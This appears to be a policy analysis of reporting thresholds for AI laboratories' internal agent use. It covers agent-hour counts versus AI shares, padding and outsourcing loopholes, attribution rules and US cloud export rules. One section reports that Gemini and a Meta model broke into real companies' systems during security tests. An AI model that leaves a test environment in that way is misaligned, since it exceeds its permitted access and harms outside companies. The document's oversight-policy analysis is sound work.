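Absolute counts are harder to manipulate than proportions, because adding employees or chips does not lower them, but a company could still lower a count by labeling research sessions as product work. For example, it might log an agent that improves a training program as maintaining customer software. Auditors could check for this by looking at which code the agent changed, which is more reliable than asking which department paid for the session.

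A law could also define the total by activity, as Charnock and colleagues define internal use, so that moving staff to another department would not change the total. It could also borrow from accounting rules, which normally require a listed company that reorganises its business segments to restate earlier figures on the new basis. If an AI company had to do the same, reclassifying 750 people would lower its past shares as well, and the regulator could see that the drop came from the new definition. If companies reported human hours and agent-hours separately, the regulator could also easily spot human hours that more than double in a month without any hiring.

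### Firms that stay below size lines

Companies might also limit their growth to stay below a threshold. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees. For example, a firm of that size has had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and share profits with its staff.

Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied these rules in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. Without the rules, the number of firms should decline smoothly as firm size increases. In the data, there are too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above. They used a model of how firms choose their size to estimate the cost of the rules from this pattern. A firm gives up more by stopping at 49 employees if it would otherwise have 80 than if it would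 otherwise have 51, so a wider gap above 50 indicates a higher cost.

"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates that French labour rules for firms with 50 or more employees cost those firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy is 3.4% of GDP when wages adjust only partly, as they do in France, and 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

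Some of the firms just below the threshold may have underreported their headcount rather than stayed small. *L'impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés sur la taille des entreprises françaises* (Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier, 2011) compares two sources of data on French firms. The drop in the number of firms at 50 employees was clear in tax returns, where firms state their total headcount, but much weaker in payroll declarations, which list individual employees. This weakens the estimate of lost growth but strengthens the case for checking reported figures against detailed records, which for AI companies would be the agent logs.

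Rules about disclosure can have similar effects. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the United States delayed some requirements on internal controls for listed companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that companies with an incentive to stay below this threshold invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and published more bad news than comparable firms. This case is closer to AI reporting than the French study is, because the companies were avoiding scrutiny of their internal processes.

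How strongly AI companies would react depends on the consequences of reporting. A tax of 2.3% on the model laboratory's labour would be equivalent to about 220 of its human hours a month, while preparing the report takes 16. A laboratory would be very unlikely to slow its research to save 16 hours. If reporting led to inspections, limits on the use of agents or unwelcome publicity, the incentive to avoid it could be much larger than in France.

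Staying just below a threshold would also be easier with agents than with employees. A firm can adjust its headcount only by whole employees and may find it hard to dismiss one, whereas a laboratory could set its scheduling software to stop at 990,000 agent-hours each month. But this would appeal only to a laboratory that wanted slightly more than a million. A laboratory that wanted three million would lose two thirds of its agents' work, which would probably cost it far more than reporting.

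A share threshold would give companies different incentives from the French rule. Hiring another researcher brings a French firm closer to 50 employees, but it takes an AI laboratory further below an 80% share. The French results are therefore a better guide to how companies would respond to a count threshold than to a share threshold, where the main risk is padding.

Under a 2019 French law, many obligations begin only after a firm has been at or above the relevant size threshold for five consecutive years, so a firm that exceeds it briefly avoids them. A five-year delay would make little sense for AI companies, since SSI, founded in 2024, would be exempt until at least 2029.

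## Fast-growing laboratories

A laboratory that hires quickly can add thousands of agents without reporting a higher AI share, as long as its human hours grow as fast as its agent-hours. The table shows one hypothetical laboratory over a year of growth, again with q = 1 and 160 hours per person a month.

| | Start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 200 | 600 | 1,200 |
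| Agent-hours per human hour | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Agent-hours a month | 96,000 | 576,000 | 1,152,000 |
| AI share | 75% | 86% | 86% |
| Must report at 80%? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must report at 1,000,000 hours? | No | No | Yes |

In the second half of the year, the laboratory doubles its agent-hours while its share stays at 86%. Faster hiring could have kept the share flat in the first half too. With 1,200 staff after six months instead of 600, the ratio would still have been 3 and the share 75%, even though agent-hours had grown sixfold. Losing staff raises the share. If 50 of the original 200 researchers had left, it would have risen to 80% without any new agents.

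If staff and agents each grow at a steady rate within each half-year, the laboratory passes the share threshold in month 3 and the count threshold in month 11. Over those eight months, its agent-hours rise from 235,000 a month to just over a million, while its share rises from 81% to 86%. A government that used only the count threshold would receive no report until month 11. If it used only the share threshold, it would receive a report in month 3 but learn little about the later growth.

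### How fast agent use is growing

OpenAI's agent-to-human ratio rose from 3.1 in mid-August 2026 to 5.7 in the figures it published on 18 November. If growth is steady, the doubling time is

doubling time = period × log 2 / log (growth factor)

The growth factor is 5.7 / 3.1, or 1.84. The doubling time is 2.3 months if the later figure describes mid-October, two months after the first, and 3.4 months if it describes mid-November. Two figures are too few to establish a trend, since a busy fortnight or a tool that OpenAI had only just begun to log could account for part of the rise.

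There is a third point. iXBT reports that agent use rose to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day from 0.5, a level that Infobae's account places in May. Whether growth then slowed depends on the unresolved question of whether the 5.7 is per workday or per calendar day:

- If all the figures are per workday, the doubling time lengthened from 1.1 months between May and August to 2.3 months between August and October.
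- If the May and October figures are per calendar day, they come to 0.7 and 8.0 per workday. The doubling time was then 1.4 months in the first period and 1.5 in the second, so growth hardly slowed at all.

According to TechRadar, the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose 62% between September and October, a rate that doubles spending every 1.4 months. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that the typical research employee's output rose 124-fold between December and August. That would be a doubling every five weeks, but from a very low base, since the median researcher hardly used agents at the start of the year.

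The ratio also understates the growth in agent-hours at a company that is hiring. If OpenAI's research staff grew by 10% while the ratio rose 1.84-fold, its agent-hours roughly doubled. None of these rates is safe to project far ahead. At a doubling time of 2.3 months, the ratio would reach about 220 within a year, which OpenAI may not have enough chips to support.

### What slower reporting would have missed

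The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the level at the start of the year as "effectively nothing". If Anthropic had filed a report each February, a government's latest figure in November would still have been under 1%.

Quarterly reports would have done better, but how much better depends on how the index rose between the two published figures. Suppose Anthropic had reported in mid-February, mid-May and mid-August, starting from 1%. The May report would have shown 13.5% if the index rose by the same number of points each month, but only 5% if it grew by the same percentage each month. With a threshold of 10%, the government would have learned in May that Anthropic had passed it in the first case. In the second case, Anthropic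 would have passed 10% in late June and reported it in August, when the index was already 26%.

Companies also need time to prepare their figures. Anthropic published its August index on 17 September, the day Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) appeared. OpenAI published its mid-August ratio three weeks after measuring it. In three weeks, agent-hours grow by 23% if they double every 2.3 months and by 38% if they double every 1.5 months.

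Anthropic built its index by examining internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Once a company has set up its logging, it could total its agent-hours each month with much less effort. It would therefore be reasonable to report agent-hours monthly and an index quarterly. Mint reports that Anthropic already plans to publish its new metrics regularly.

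### Averages, crossings and rates of change

A law has to specify the period over which a company measures its use. A longer period makes the result less sensitive to a single project but delays the report. The next table applies three averaging periods to the model laboratory, assuming that its agent-hours keep doubling every six months after the first year.

| Averaging period | Month in which the average passes 1,000,000 agent-hours | Agent-hours in that month |
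|---|---|---|
| One month | 11 | 1.03 million |
| Three months | 12 | 1.15 million |
| Twelve months | 16 | 1.83 million |

For this laboratory, a three-month average delays the warning by only one month, but it can hide a large project. If a company that normally uses 300,000 agent-hours a month ran a project as big as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, its use would reach 1.18 million agent-hours that month, but its three-month average would be 593,000. A government worried about thousands of coordinated agents would want to know about that month's use.

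Very short periods can also be unrepresentative. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments on 20 July, and the number of chips in use for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. A measurement from the following week would have been a poor guide to the year. Anthropic reported that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute and 12% of the part used for AI-driven research, but both figures come from one sample week in July. The law should set the period in advance, because a company that chooses its own sample week can choose a favourable one.

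Instead of reporting on fixed dates, a company could report within a set period, for example 15 days, each time it crosses a threshold. The government would be informed sooner, but a single threshold would produce only one report. A series of thresholds, each double the last, would produce further reports as use grows. With thresholds at 125,000, 250,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000 agent-hours, the model laboratory would report in months 1, 4, 6 and 11. A quarterly schedule would require the same number of reports, but threshold reports come closer together when growth is faster. OpenAI's elevenfold rise between May and October would have crossed three or four such thresholds if its staff numbers had stayed the same.

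Even with a series of increasing thresholds, the government cannot tell whether a company that files nothing is below the next one or has stopped measuring its internal AI use. A brief quarterly return would let the government distinguish the two cases.

A rule could also use growth as the trigger and require a company to report whenever its agent-hours doubled within three months. The model laboratory would report in month 3, when its use was still less than a quarter of the count threshold. But it would not have to report in the second half of the year, when its agent-hours grew by 41% a quarter, even though it added 576,000 monthly agent-hours in that half, compared with 480,000 in the first. A start-up that went from one agent to two would also have to report, so the rule would need a minimum size.

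Growth rates matter most for oversight, because companies cannot train reviewers as fast as they can start agents. OpenAI reports that its documented human effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, through hiring and transfers. This was the largest absolute increase among its major research areas, but agent use grew far faster. Only part of the added effort can have gone into checking agents. At Anthropic, people see only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that automated monitors flag.

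Pistillo and colleagues suggest a more direct warning sign. They argue that if a surge of flags makes people take longer to review and fix what the monitors find, the delay could be a sign that a government may need to intervene. This would detect strain that a growth rule might miss, for instance at a company whose use of agents grew slowly while half of its reviewers left. But the delay appears only once the reviewers are already behind, whereas fast growth in agent-hours could give earlier warning.

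### How fixed thresholds age

As agent use grows across the industry, a fixed count applies to more companies. Suppose one company uses 1.6 million agent-hours a month, two use 800,000 each, four use 400,000, eight use 200,000 and 16 use 100,000. The table compares the trial count threshold with one set at a tenth of the largest company's use, as all the companies repeatedly double their use.

| Times that use has doubled | Companies above 1,000,000 agent-hours | A tenth of the leader's agent-hours | Companies above that level |
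|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 160,000 | 15 |
| 1 | 3 | 320,000 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 | 640,000 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 1,280,000 | 15 |
| 4 | 31 | 2,560,000 | 15 |

If use doubled every 2.3 months, the fixed threshold would go from covering one company to all 31 in about nine months. If use doubled every six months, this would take two years.

A threshold set at a fixed share also becomes outdated. Two doublings of the agent-to-human ratio raise a company's agent share from 50% to 80%, and once almost every laboratory is above 80%, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them. Measuring each company's share against the leader's would not help much, because shares bunch together near 100%.

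The best available evidence on how fixed thresholds age concerns training compute. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many publicly released models would exceed fixed thresholds by the end of 2028. They expected the total compute used for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates (3.4-fold and 6.3-fold) with weights they describe as subjective. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

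Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used roughly 90% of the compute. They assumed that this pattern would continue and drew the largest model's share of the total at random, mostly between 5% and 50%. Across 1,000 simulations, the median was 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 operations, the figure in SB 53, the median was 81 models, with an interval of 45 to 148.

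Those totals are cumulative, while the paper's results for relative thresholds count only each year's new models. Subtracting each year's median total from the next gives approximate yearly numbers for comparison:

| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
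| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

The fixed thresholds cover more new models every year, while the median forecast for the relative threshold stays at about 15 a year. That forecast is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 7 to 35 models for 2028. The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest also varied, from 7 to 19 a year between 2020 and 2023.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and every observed number fell within their 90% intervals. This is a weak test because they had fitted the model to data that included those years.

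A little evidence comes from after that period. Epoch AI had counted 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-April 2025, six of them released in the previous two months. At that rate of three a month, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the median forecast of 45 but inside the interval of 32 to 64. There were two models above 10^26 in April, and the forecast for December was 3 to 11. Nobody appears to have published a later check, so the forecast for 2026 onwards is largely untested.

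The forecast also counts models, while a reporting law would count companies, and one company may release several models a year. The number of companies above a threshold should therefore grow more slowly than the number of models. However, a threshold based on agent-hours could become outdated sooner than one based on compute. Growth of 4.1-fold a year means doubling every 5.9 months, compared with 2.3 months for OpenAI's ratio.

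### Tying the threshold to the leading company

A relative threshold would keep the number of reports manageable, but it would rise as agent use rises. If the leader is Anthropic, which uses roughly 22 million agent-hours a month, a threshold of a tenth of the leader's use would be 2.2 million. A laboratory using 5 million agent-hours would have to report. If Anthropic then increased its use fivefold, the threshold would rise to 11 million. The laboratory could double its use to 10 million and no longer have to report, even though it would have twice as many agents that could misbehave.

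Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from how close it is to the frontier. The same distinction applies to agents. A company's agents could do just as much damage if a competitor had more of them, so a government worried about the AI workforce should prefer a fixed threshold. Relative size matters more for acceleration, since the laboratories with the most agents and chips are the most likely to advance the frontier. But a laboratory a year behind the leader may soon develop the same dangerous capabilities, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

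If the government published a threshold set at a tenth of the leader's agent-hours, competitors could multiply it by ten and learn the leader's total, which it may have supplied in confidence. Rounding the threshold would hide the exact figure but not the scale. If the leader halved its agent use during a safety pause, the threshold would also halve, and some companies would have to report even though their own use hadn't changed.

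A government could instead index the threshold to what agents can do. If a new generation of agents did in one hour what the previous one did in two, the threshold would fall from 1,000,000 agent-hours to 500,000. The threshold would become stricter as agents became more capable, which answers the main objection to following the leader. But the government would need a reliable estimate of the work done per agent-hour, and the staff polls at OpenAI suggest that this is hard to get. Reviewing the threshold every six months would be simpler, and officials could consider new evidence about the agents before changing it.

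The growing number of companies is a serious problem only if each report takes a lot of work. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could either lighten the duties on less risky models and expand their own capacity, or exclude some models. For agent-hours, the first option seems better. Thirty-one companies could each report a few monthly totals with little effort, so a government could keep a fixed threshold for reporting and use a relative threshold only to choose which companies to inspect. If a company drops below the relative threshold only because the leader has grown, the government should keep inspecting it until its own use falls.

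## Laboratories that rely on outside clouds, models and contractors

The worked examples so far assume that all of a laboratory's agents run on its own systems. But a laboratory can also run its agents on computers rented from a cloud provider, buy another company's model by the token, or pay a contractor whose agents do the work. A law therefore needs an attribution rule, which assigns each agent-hour to a company.

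Suppose a laboratory has 800 research staff and an agent-to-human ratio of 10. Its staff work 128,000 hours a month and its agents run for 1.28 million, so AI accounts for 91% of the total hours and the laboratory is above both trial thresholds. If it runs 70% of its agents through a vendor and the law counts only the laboratory's own systems, its measured total falls to 384,000 agent-hours and its AI share to 75%. It would then not have to report under either threshold, although it does the same research with the same number of agents.

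| Part of agent-hours run through a vendor | Agent-hours on own systems | AI share on own systems | Must report at 80%? | Must report at 1,000,000 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,280,000 | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | 960,000 | 88% | Yes | No |
| 50% | 640,000 | 83% | Yes | No |
| 70% | 384,000 | 75% | No | No |

The laboratory drops below the count threshold once the vendor runs 22% of its agent-hours, but stays above the share threshold until the vendor runs 60%. A laboratory with a ratio of 100 would need to outsource 96% of its agent-hours to bring its share below 80%. Anthropic, with roughly 22 million agent-hours a month, would need to outsource more than 95% of them to fall below the count threshold. Outsourcing is therefore a problem mainly with laboratories not far above a threshold.

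### Who holds the records

A laboratory that rents computers keeps good records because it starts the agents itself, and its logs show when each one ran and what it wrote. The cloud provider knows mainly how many chips the laboratory rented and for how long. But if "own systems" means computers that the laboratory owns, a laboratory that rents all its chips has a count of zero. Some of this renting already worries the US government. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 mainly targets companies in China and other restricted countries that rent US computing power from data centres in third countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

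A laboratory that pays for a model by the token usually runs the program that turns the model into an agent by sending it instructions and carrying out the commands it returns. The laboratory can therefore count both agent-hours and tokens. The model's developer counts tokens for billing, but it may be unable to tell whether ten requests came from one agent or ten.

The developer could estimate agent-hours from tokens, but not reliably. The model laboratory's 896,000 outsourced agent-hours would generate about 133 billion tokens at the rate of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project. At 50,000 tokens an hour, they would generate only 45 billion, and a developer that assumed the Navier–Stokes rate would estimate about 303,000 agent-hours.

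Even leading laboratories have had access to competitors' models. Delaney and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. They expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that substantially speed up AI research, which would make access to competitors' models less useful. Where laboratories still use these models, a law could easily fail to cover that use. SB 53's duties on internal use, for instance, refer to a developer's use of "its frontier models", which seems to exclude models it buys.

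When a contractor's agents do the work, the laboratory may receive only a finished product and an invoice. Whether this counts as internal use depends on the definition. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* uses a definition limited to systems available only inside the developer, which, read literally, excludes agents at a contractor. But Delaney and colleagues treat contractors with privileged access as insiders, like employees.

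| | Renting computers | Buying a model by the token | Paying a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agents | Laboratory | Usually the laboratory | Contractor |
| Who can count agent-hours | Laboratory | Laboratory | Contractor |
| Who can count tokens | Laboratory | Laboratory and the model's developer | Contractor and the developer of the model it uses |
| What the supplier knows | Chips rented and hours of use | Tokens, and possibly the text | What its own agents did |
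| What runs on the laboratory's own hardware | Nothing | The agent program, but not the model | Nothing |

In all three arrangements, the laboratory's own researchers remain in the total, so leaving out the outsourced agents lowers the laboratory's share as well as its count.

### What Irregular knew before its clients

A laboratory may learn late what agents have done at a contractor, outside its own systems. In May 2026, Google's Gemini accessed the systems of three real companies during a test run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cybersecurity skills, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Irregular told Google at the end of July, as Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports, and Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company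 during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta also learned from Irregular that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test.

Google and Meta may still have had records. If their models ran on their own servers during the tests, the companies could have counted the tokens without knowing that an agent had left the test environment.

Laboratories can sometimes check such work themselves. Anthropic found three similar incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, according to Hamit (2026) in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. It may have done so only after Irregular contacted it. *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected laboratories in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July.

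Tests alone are unlikely to put a laboratory over a count threshold. If each of Anthropic's runs had lasted an hour, they would total 14% of the trial threshold for one month, and the company may well have spread them over several months. An AI taking a test is not doing research, so these hours matter for monitoring the AI workforce but not for tracking acceleration.

### Ownership, control and benefit

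An attribution rule could assign agent-hours to the company that owns the hardware, the company that controls the agents, or the company that benefits from the work. To compare these three rules, suppose the model laboratory's agents run for 384,000 hours on its own chips, 400,000 on rented chips, 300,000 on a model it buys by the token, and 196,000 at a contractor.

| Rule | Agent-hours assigned to the laboratory | AI share | Main gap | Main risk of double counting |
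|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of hardware | 384,000 | 75% | Everything on rented or outside computers | Low, unless ownership is unclear |
| Control of agents | 1,084,000 | 89% | Contractors' agents | Several companies can stop the same agent |
| Benefit from the work | 1,280,000 | 91% | Work with no buyer yet | Several companies use the same work |

Counting agent-hours by who owns the chips is easy to check because companies keep records of what they own. But when a laboratory rents chips, this method assigns its agent-hours to a company that doesn't employ its researchers. A cloud provider with 400 customers that each use 5,000 agent-hours would have a count of two million, though none of its customers is close to the trial threshold. The provider's AI share would be meaningless because its customers employ the people who work with these agents. A laboratory could also reduce its count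 to zero by selling its chips to an investment fund and renting them back.

A rule based on control would assign an agent to the company that gives it tasks and decides what it may access. This suits a government concerned about oversight, since that company can best supervise the agent. The law should not define control as the ability to stop an agent. A cloud provider can do that by cutting off a customer, and a model developer can do it by closing an account, so both might report the same hours as the company using the agent.

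The control rule's weakness is that a laboratory can lower its count by contracting work out. If the model laboratory moved another 100,000 agent-hours to its contractor, its count would fall to 984,000. The contractor might not have to report either. If the laboratory divided its 896,000 outsourced hours among ten contractors, each would run only 89,600 for it.

The benefit rule would count all of these hours, but benefit is hard to define. Suppose a contractor's agents spend 200,000 hours making a set of training tasks, which the contractor sells to five laboratories. If each laboratory reports the full 200,000, the industry total is one million hours. Splitting the hours in proportion to what each laboratory paid would correct the total, but only once the contractor had found all its buyers, possibly months after the agents did the work.

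The best compromise is probably for a laboratory to count the agents it directs, plus those that a contractor runs on its instructions. The contractor would count the agents behind its ready-made products. If it also reported its work for clients, it would list those agent-hours separately so that the government could leave them out of the industry total. The laboratory should count the contractor's staff hours only if it also counts the contractor's agent-hours. Otherwise, it could pad its staff total with people who label data by hand.

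The November export rule shows that a US agency is willing to look beyond the direct customer. According to Katten, it covers computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a company in a restricted country, including through a customer elsewhere that trains models for that company. But the agency only has to establish whether a restricted company gets too much computing power. It doesn't calculate an industry total, so double counting matters much less than it would under a reporting law.

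### Affiliates and split companies

The model laboratory could also divide itself into two companies, each with 400 staff and 640,000 agent-hours. Each would be below the count threshold but would still have a share of 91%. Separating the people from the agents would work less well. A company with 790 researchers and no agents would have a share of 0%, but its sister company, with ten staff and all the agents, would have a share of 99.9% and exceed both thresholds.

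Combining companies under common control, as SB 53 does for revenue, would close this gap in the count. The export rule similarly covers any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country, and it combines the capacity of data centres that share computing resources or workloads (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If a group's cloud subsidiary and its laboratory both log the same agents, the group should count them once, just as consolidated accounts leave out sales between subsidiaries.

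Adding affiliates can have the opposite effect on a share threshold. A sister company with 5,000 staff and a ratio of 1 would lower the model laboratory's share from 91% to 69%. A law should therefore add up the affiliates' counts but calculate the share separately for each AI research organisation in the group.

Joint ventures need their own rule. Suppose two laboratories run 600,000 agent-hours each, and each owns half of a company that runs another 900,000.

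| Treatment of the joint venture | Each laboratory's count | Companies that must report | Industry total (true figure 2,100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither laboratory counts it | 600,000 | None | 2,100,000, if all three still send figures |
| Each counts half | 1,050,000 | Both laboratories | 2,100,000 |
| Each counts all of it | 1,500,000 | Both laboratories | 3,000,000 |

Counting by ownership stake gives the right total here. It would also attribute some agent-hours to passive investors, so a law might exempt stakes below a certain size.

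### What cloud and model providers could report

A cloud provider could report how many chips each customer rents, where they are and for how long, but it usually cannot see whether they are being used to train a model, answer the public's questions or run agents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* quotes a definition under which the provider manages most of the hardware while the customer controls the operating systems, storage and applications.

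A cloud provider can make only a very rough estimate of a customer's agent-hours. If a customer rents 500 chips for a month and each runs between one and ten agents, the total is between 365,000 and 3.65 million agent-hours. The provider does not know how many hours the customer's researchers work, so it cannot calculate the agents' share of total hours. A laboratory that divided its agents equally among three clouds would appear to each provider to have a third as many agents as it really has.

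Some useful information exists only inside the laboratory. For example, IFP wants companies to disclose how much compute goes to AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones. A cloud bill or token count would not show this.

Providers' figures would be more useful as a check on what laboratories report. If a laboratory reported 100,000 agent-hours but rented 5,000 chips all month, a regulator could ask what it used the chips for. Training might be a legitimate explanation. A model developer could provide a closer check, because tokens relate more directly to agent work than chips do. However, the developer might have to examine its customers' text to confirm that the tokens were used for AI research.

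Better technology could eventually let an outsider verify how a company uses its chips. IFP proposes that government and industry form a consortium to develop verification tools and coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre. A reporting law that takes effect before then would have to rely on logs, invoices and audits.

### US rules for cloud providers

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying the identities of foreign customers who rent computers from American companies. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposal in January 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the proposal would require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report transactions that could lead to the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

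The proposal would have revealed little about internal AI use at American laboratories, because an American laboratory would not be a foreign customer and running agents is different from training a model. BIS also does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws, lists it as not enacted. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a vendor's guide that mentions events of January 2026, describes the final version as still to come.

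In September 2024, BIS proposed a separate requirement for AI developers to report regularly if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or had a very large computing cluster. The proposal depended on an executive order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

Since then, most of the activity has concerned access from China. The sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act argue that BIS lacks authority to require a licence for remote use of advanced chips (Senator McCormick's office, 2025). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Caixin, *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026), and it was still moving through Congress at the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

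BIS has meanwhile acted under its existing powers. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allowed some chip exports to China on several conditions, including that the recipient screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027. It requires a licence if a supplier knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a restricted company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

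If each of those 750 chips ran one agent around the clock, the total would be about 548,000 agent-hours a month, roughly half the trial count threshold. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, the same chips would need more than ten years to reach SB 53's training threshold. The export rule therefore applies to much smaller users of compute than SB 53 does.

This rule would not require an American laboratory to report its agents. But Katten advises data-centre owners and lenders to track the compute allocated to each customer group across linked sites, and a domestic reporting law could use those totals too.

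Lawmakers would also have to define a cloud service carefully. Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the 2024 proposal had an "expansive" definition that included domain-name services, which have little to do with AI research. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises the Senate version of that bill for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A law on internal AI use would have to state whether selling access to a model by the token counts as a cloud service, because the buyer does not rent a computer in the usual sense.

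### Privacy, trade secrets and foreign suppliers

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, opposed parts of the 2024 proposal on privacy grounds. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* argues that the reports on AI training would force providers to give the government customer information that the Stored Communications Act protects from disclosure without a subpoena or other legal process. CDT also warned that keeping foreign users' names, payment details and IP addresses for long periods might violate European data protection law.

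A report on agents would need much less information. It could give a company's name and monthly totals, and small customers could be exempt. The Stored Communications Act might still be an obstacle, since a company's account details are customer information too. The simplest solution is a law requiring the laboratory to get the totals from its suppliers and submit them itself. An auditor could then compare them with the suppliers' invoices.

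Trade secrets are a separate problem because a laboratory's supplier may also be its competitor. But the supplier already knows how much the laboratory buys from it, so it would learn nothing new from a confidential report to the government. A contractor with several clients could tell each one only how many hours it worked for that client.

IFP thinks the commercial concerns are manageable even for voluntary public disclosure, because the public interest in knowing how far a company has automated its research outweighs them. It makes an exception for some details of new breakthroughs.

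Foreign suppliers are the hardest to include, since a US regulator may have no power over a contractor or data centre abroad. It does have power over an American laboratory, which is another reason to place the duty on the laboratory, but the laboratory's current contracts might not entitle it to the figures. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out the same problem with the November rule, under which data centres may need information about their customers' customers. That rule gives data centres with existing arrangements 90 days to obtain a licence, and a reporting law could give laboratories a similar period to change their contracts.

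Some suppliers might still refuse. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that, under the export rule, refusing to provide enough customer information is a warning sign that the chip supplier has to resolve. A reporting law could instead base an estimate of the missing hours on what the laboratory paid. If it paid a contractor $10 million in a month, the estimate would be about 455,000 agent-hours at $22 an hour, the rate in Anthropic's nine-agent demonstration, or two million at $5 an hour. Using the lower price would probably overstate the hours, giving the laboratory a reason to insist on seeing the contractor's logs.

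None of this would work for a foreign laboratory whose only American business is renting a cluster. The US government cannot easily require such a laboratory to report, so the cloud provider may be the government's only source of information. Identity checks and reports of chip use would still be useful for these customers, even though they cannot show how many agents the chips run.

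## Rules that combine a share with a count

A law could use both kinds of threshold to offset some of the errors that each would produce alone. The simplest version requires a report from any company that passes either threshold. A more selective version, called the combined rule here, keeps the count of 1,000,000 agent-hours a month but applies the 80% share only to companies with at least 100,000 agent-hours a month, equivalent to about 137 agents running day and night.

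### Six companies under four rules

The five model companies from earlier sections do not include a leading laboratory, so this section adds a hypothetical one with 3,000 research staff and the ratio that OpenAI reports, 5.7 agent hours for each staff hour. Its staff work 480,000 hours a month and its agents run for 2,736,000 hours, so AI does 85% of the work if q is 1. The table shows which companies would have to report, with the fast-growing laboratory as it stood after six months.

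| Company | Staff | Agent-hours a month | AI share | Share only | Count only | Either | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | 3,000 | 2,736,000 | 85% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Near-frontier laboratory | 60 | 288,000 | 97% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software start-up | 5 | 16,000 | 95% | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Diversified company | 20,000 | 3,200,000 | 50% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
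| Fast-growing laboratory | 600 | 576,000 | 86% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outsourcing laboratory, all agents | 800 | 1,280,000 | 91% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsourcing laboratory, own systems only | 800 | 384,000 | 75% | No | No | No | No |

A share threshold alone misses the diversified company, which has 600 AI researchers, and needlessly covers the start-up. A count threshold alone classifies both correctly but misses the near-frontier laboratory and, until month 11, the fast-growing one. A rule that accepts either threshold covers every laboratory, but also the start-up and the thousands of firms like it. The combined rule classifies all six companies correctly if the outsourcing laboratory counts all its agents.

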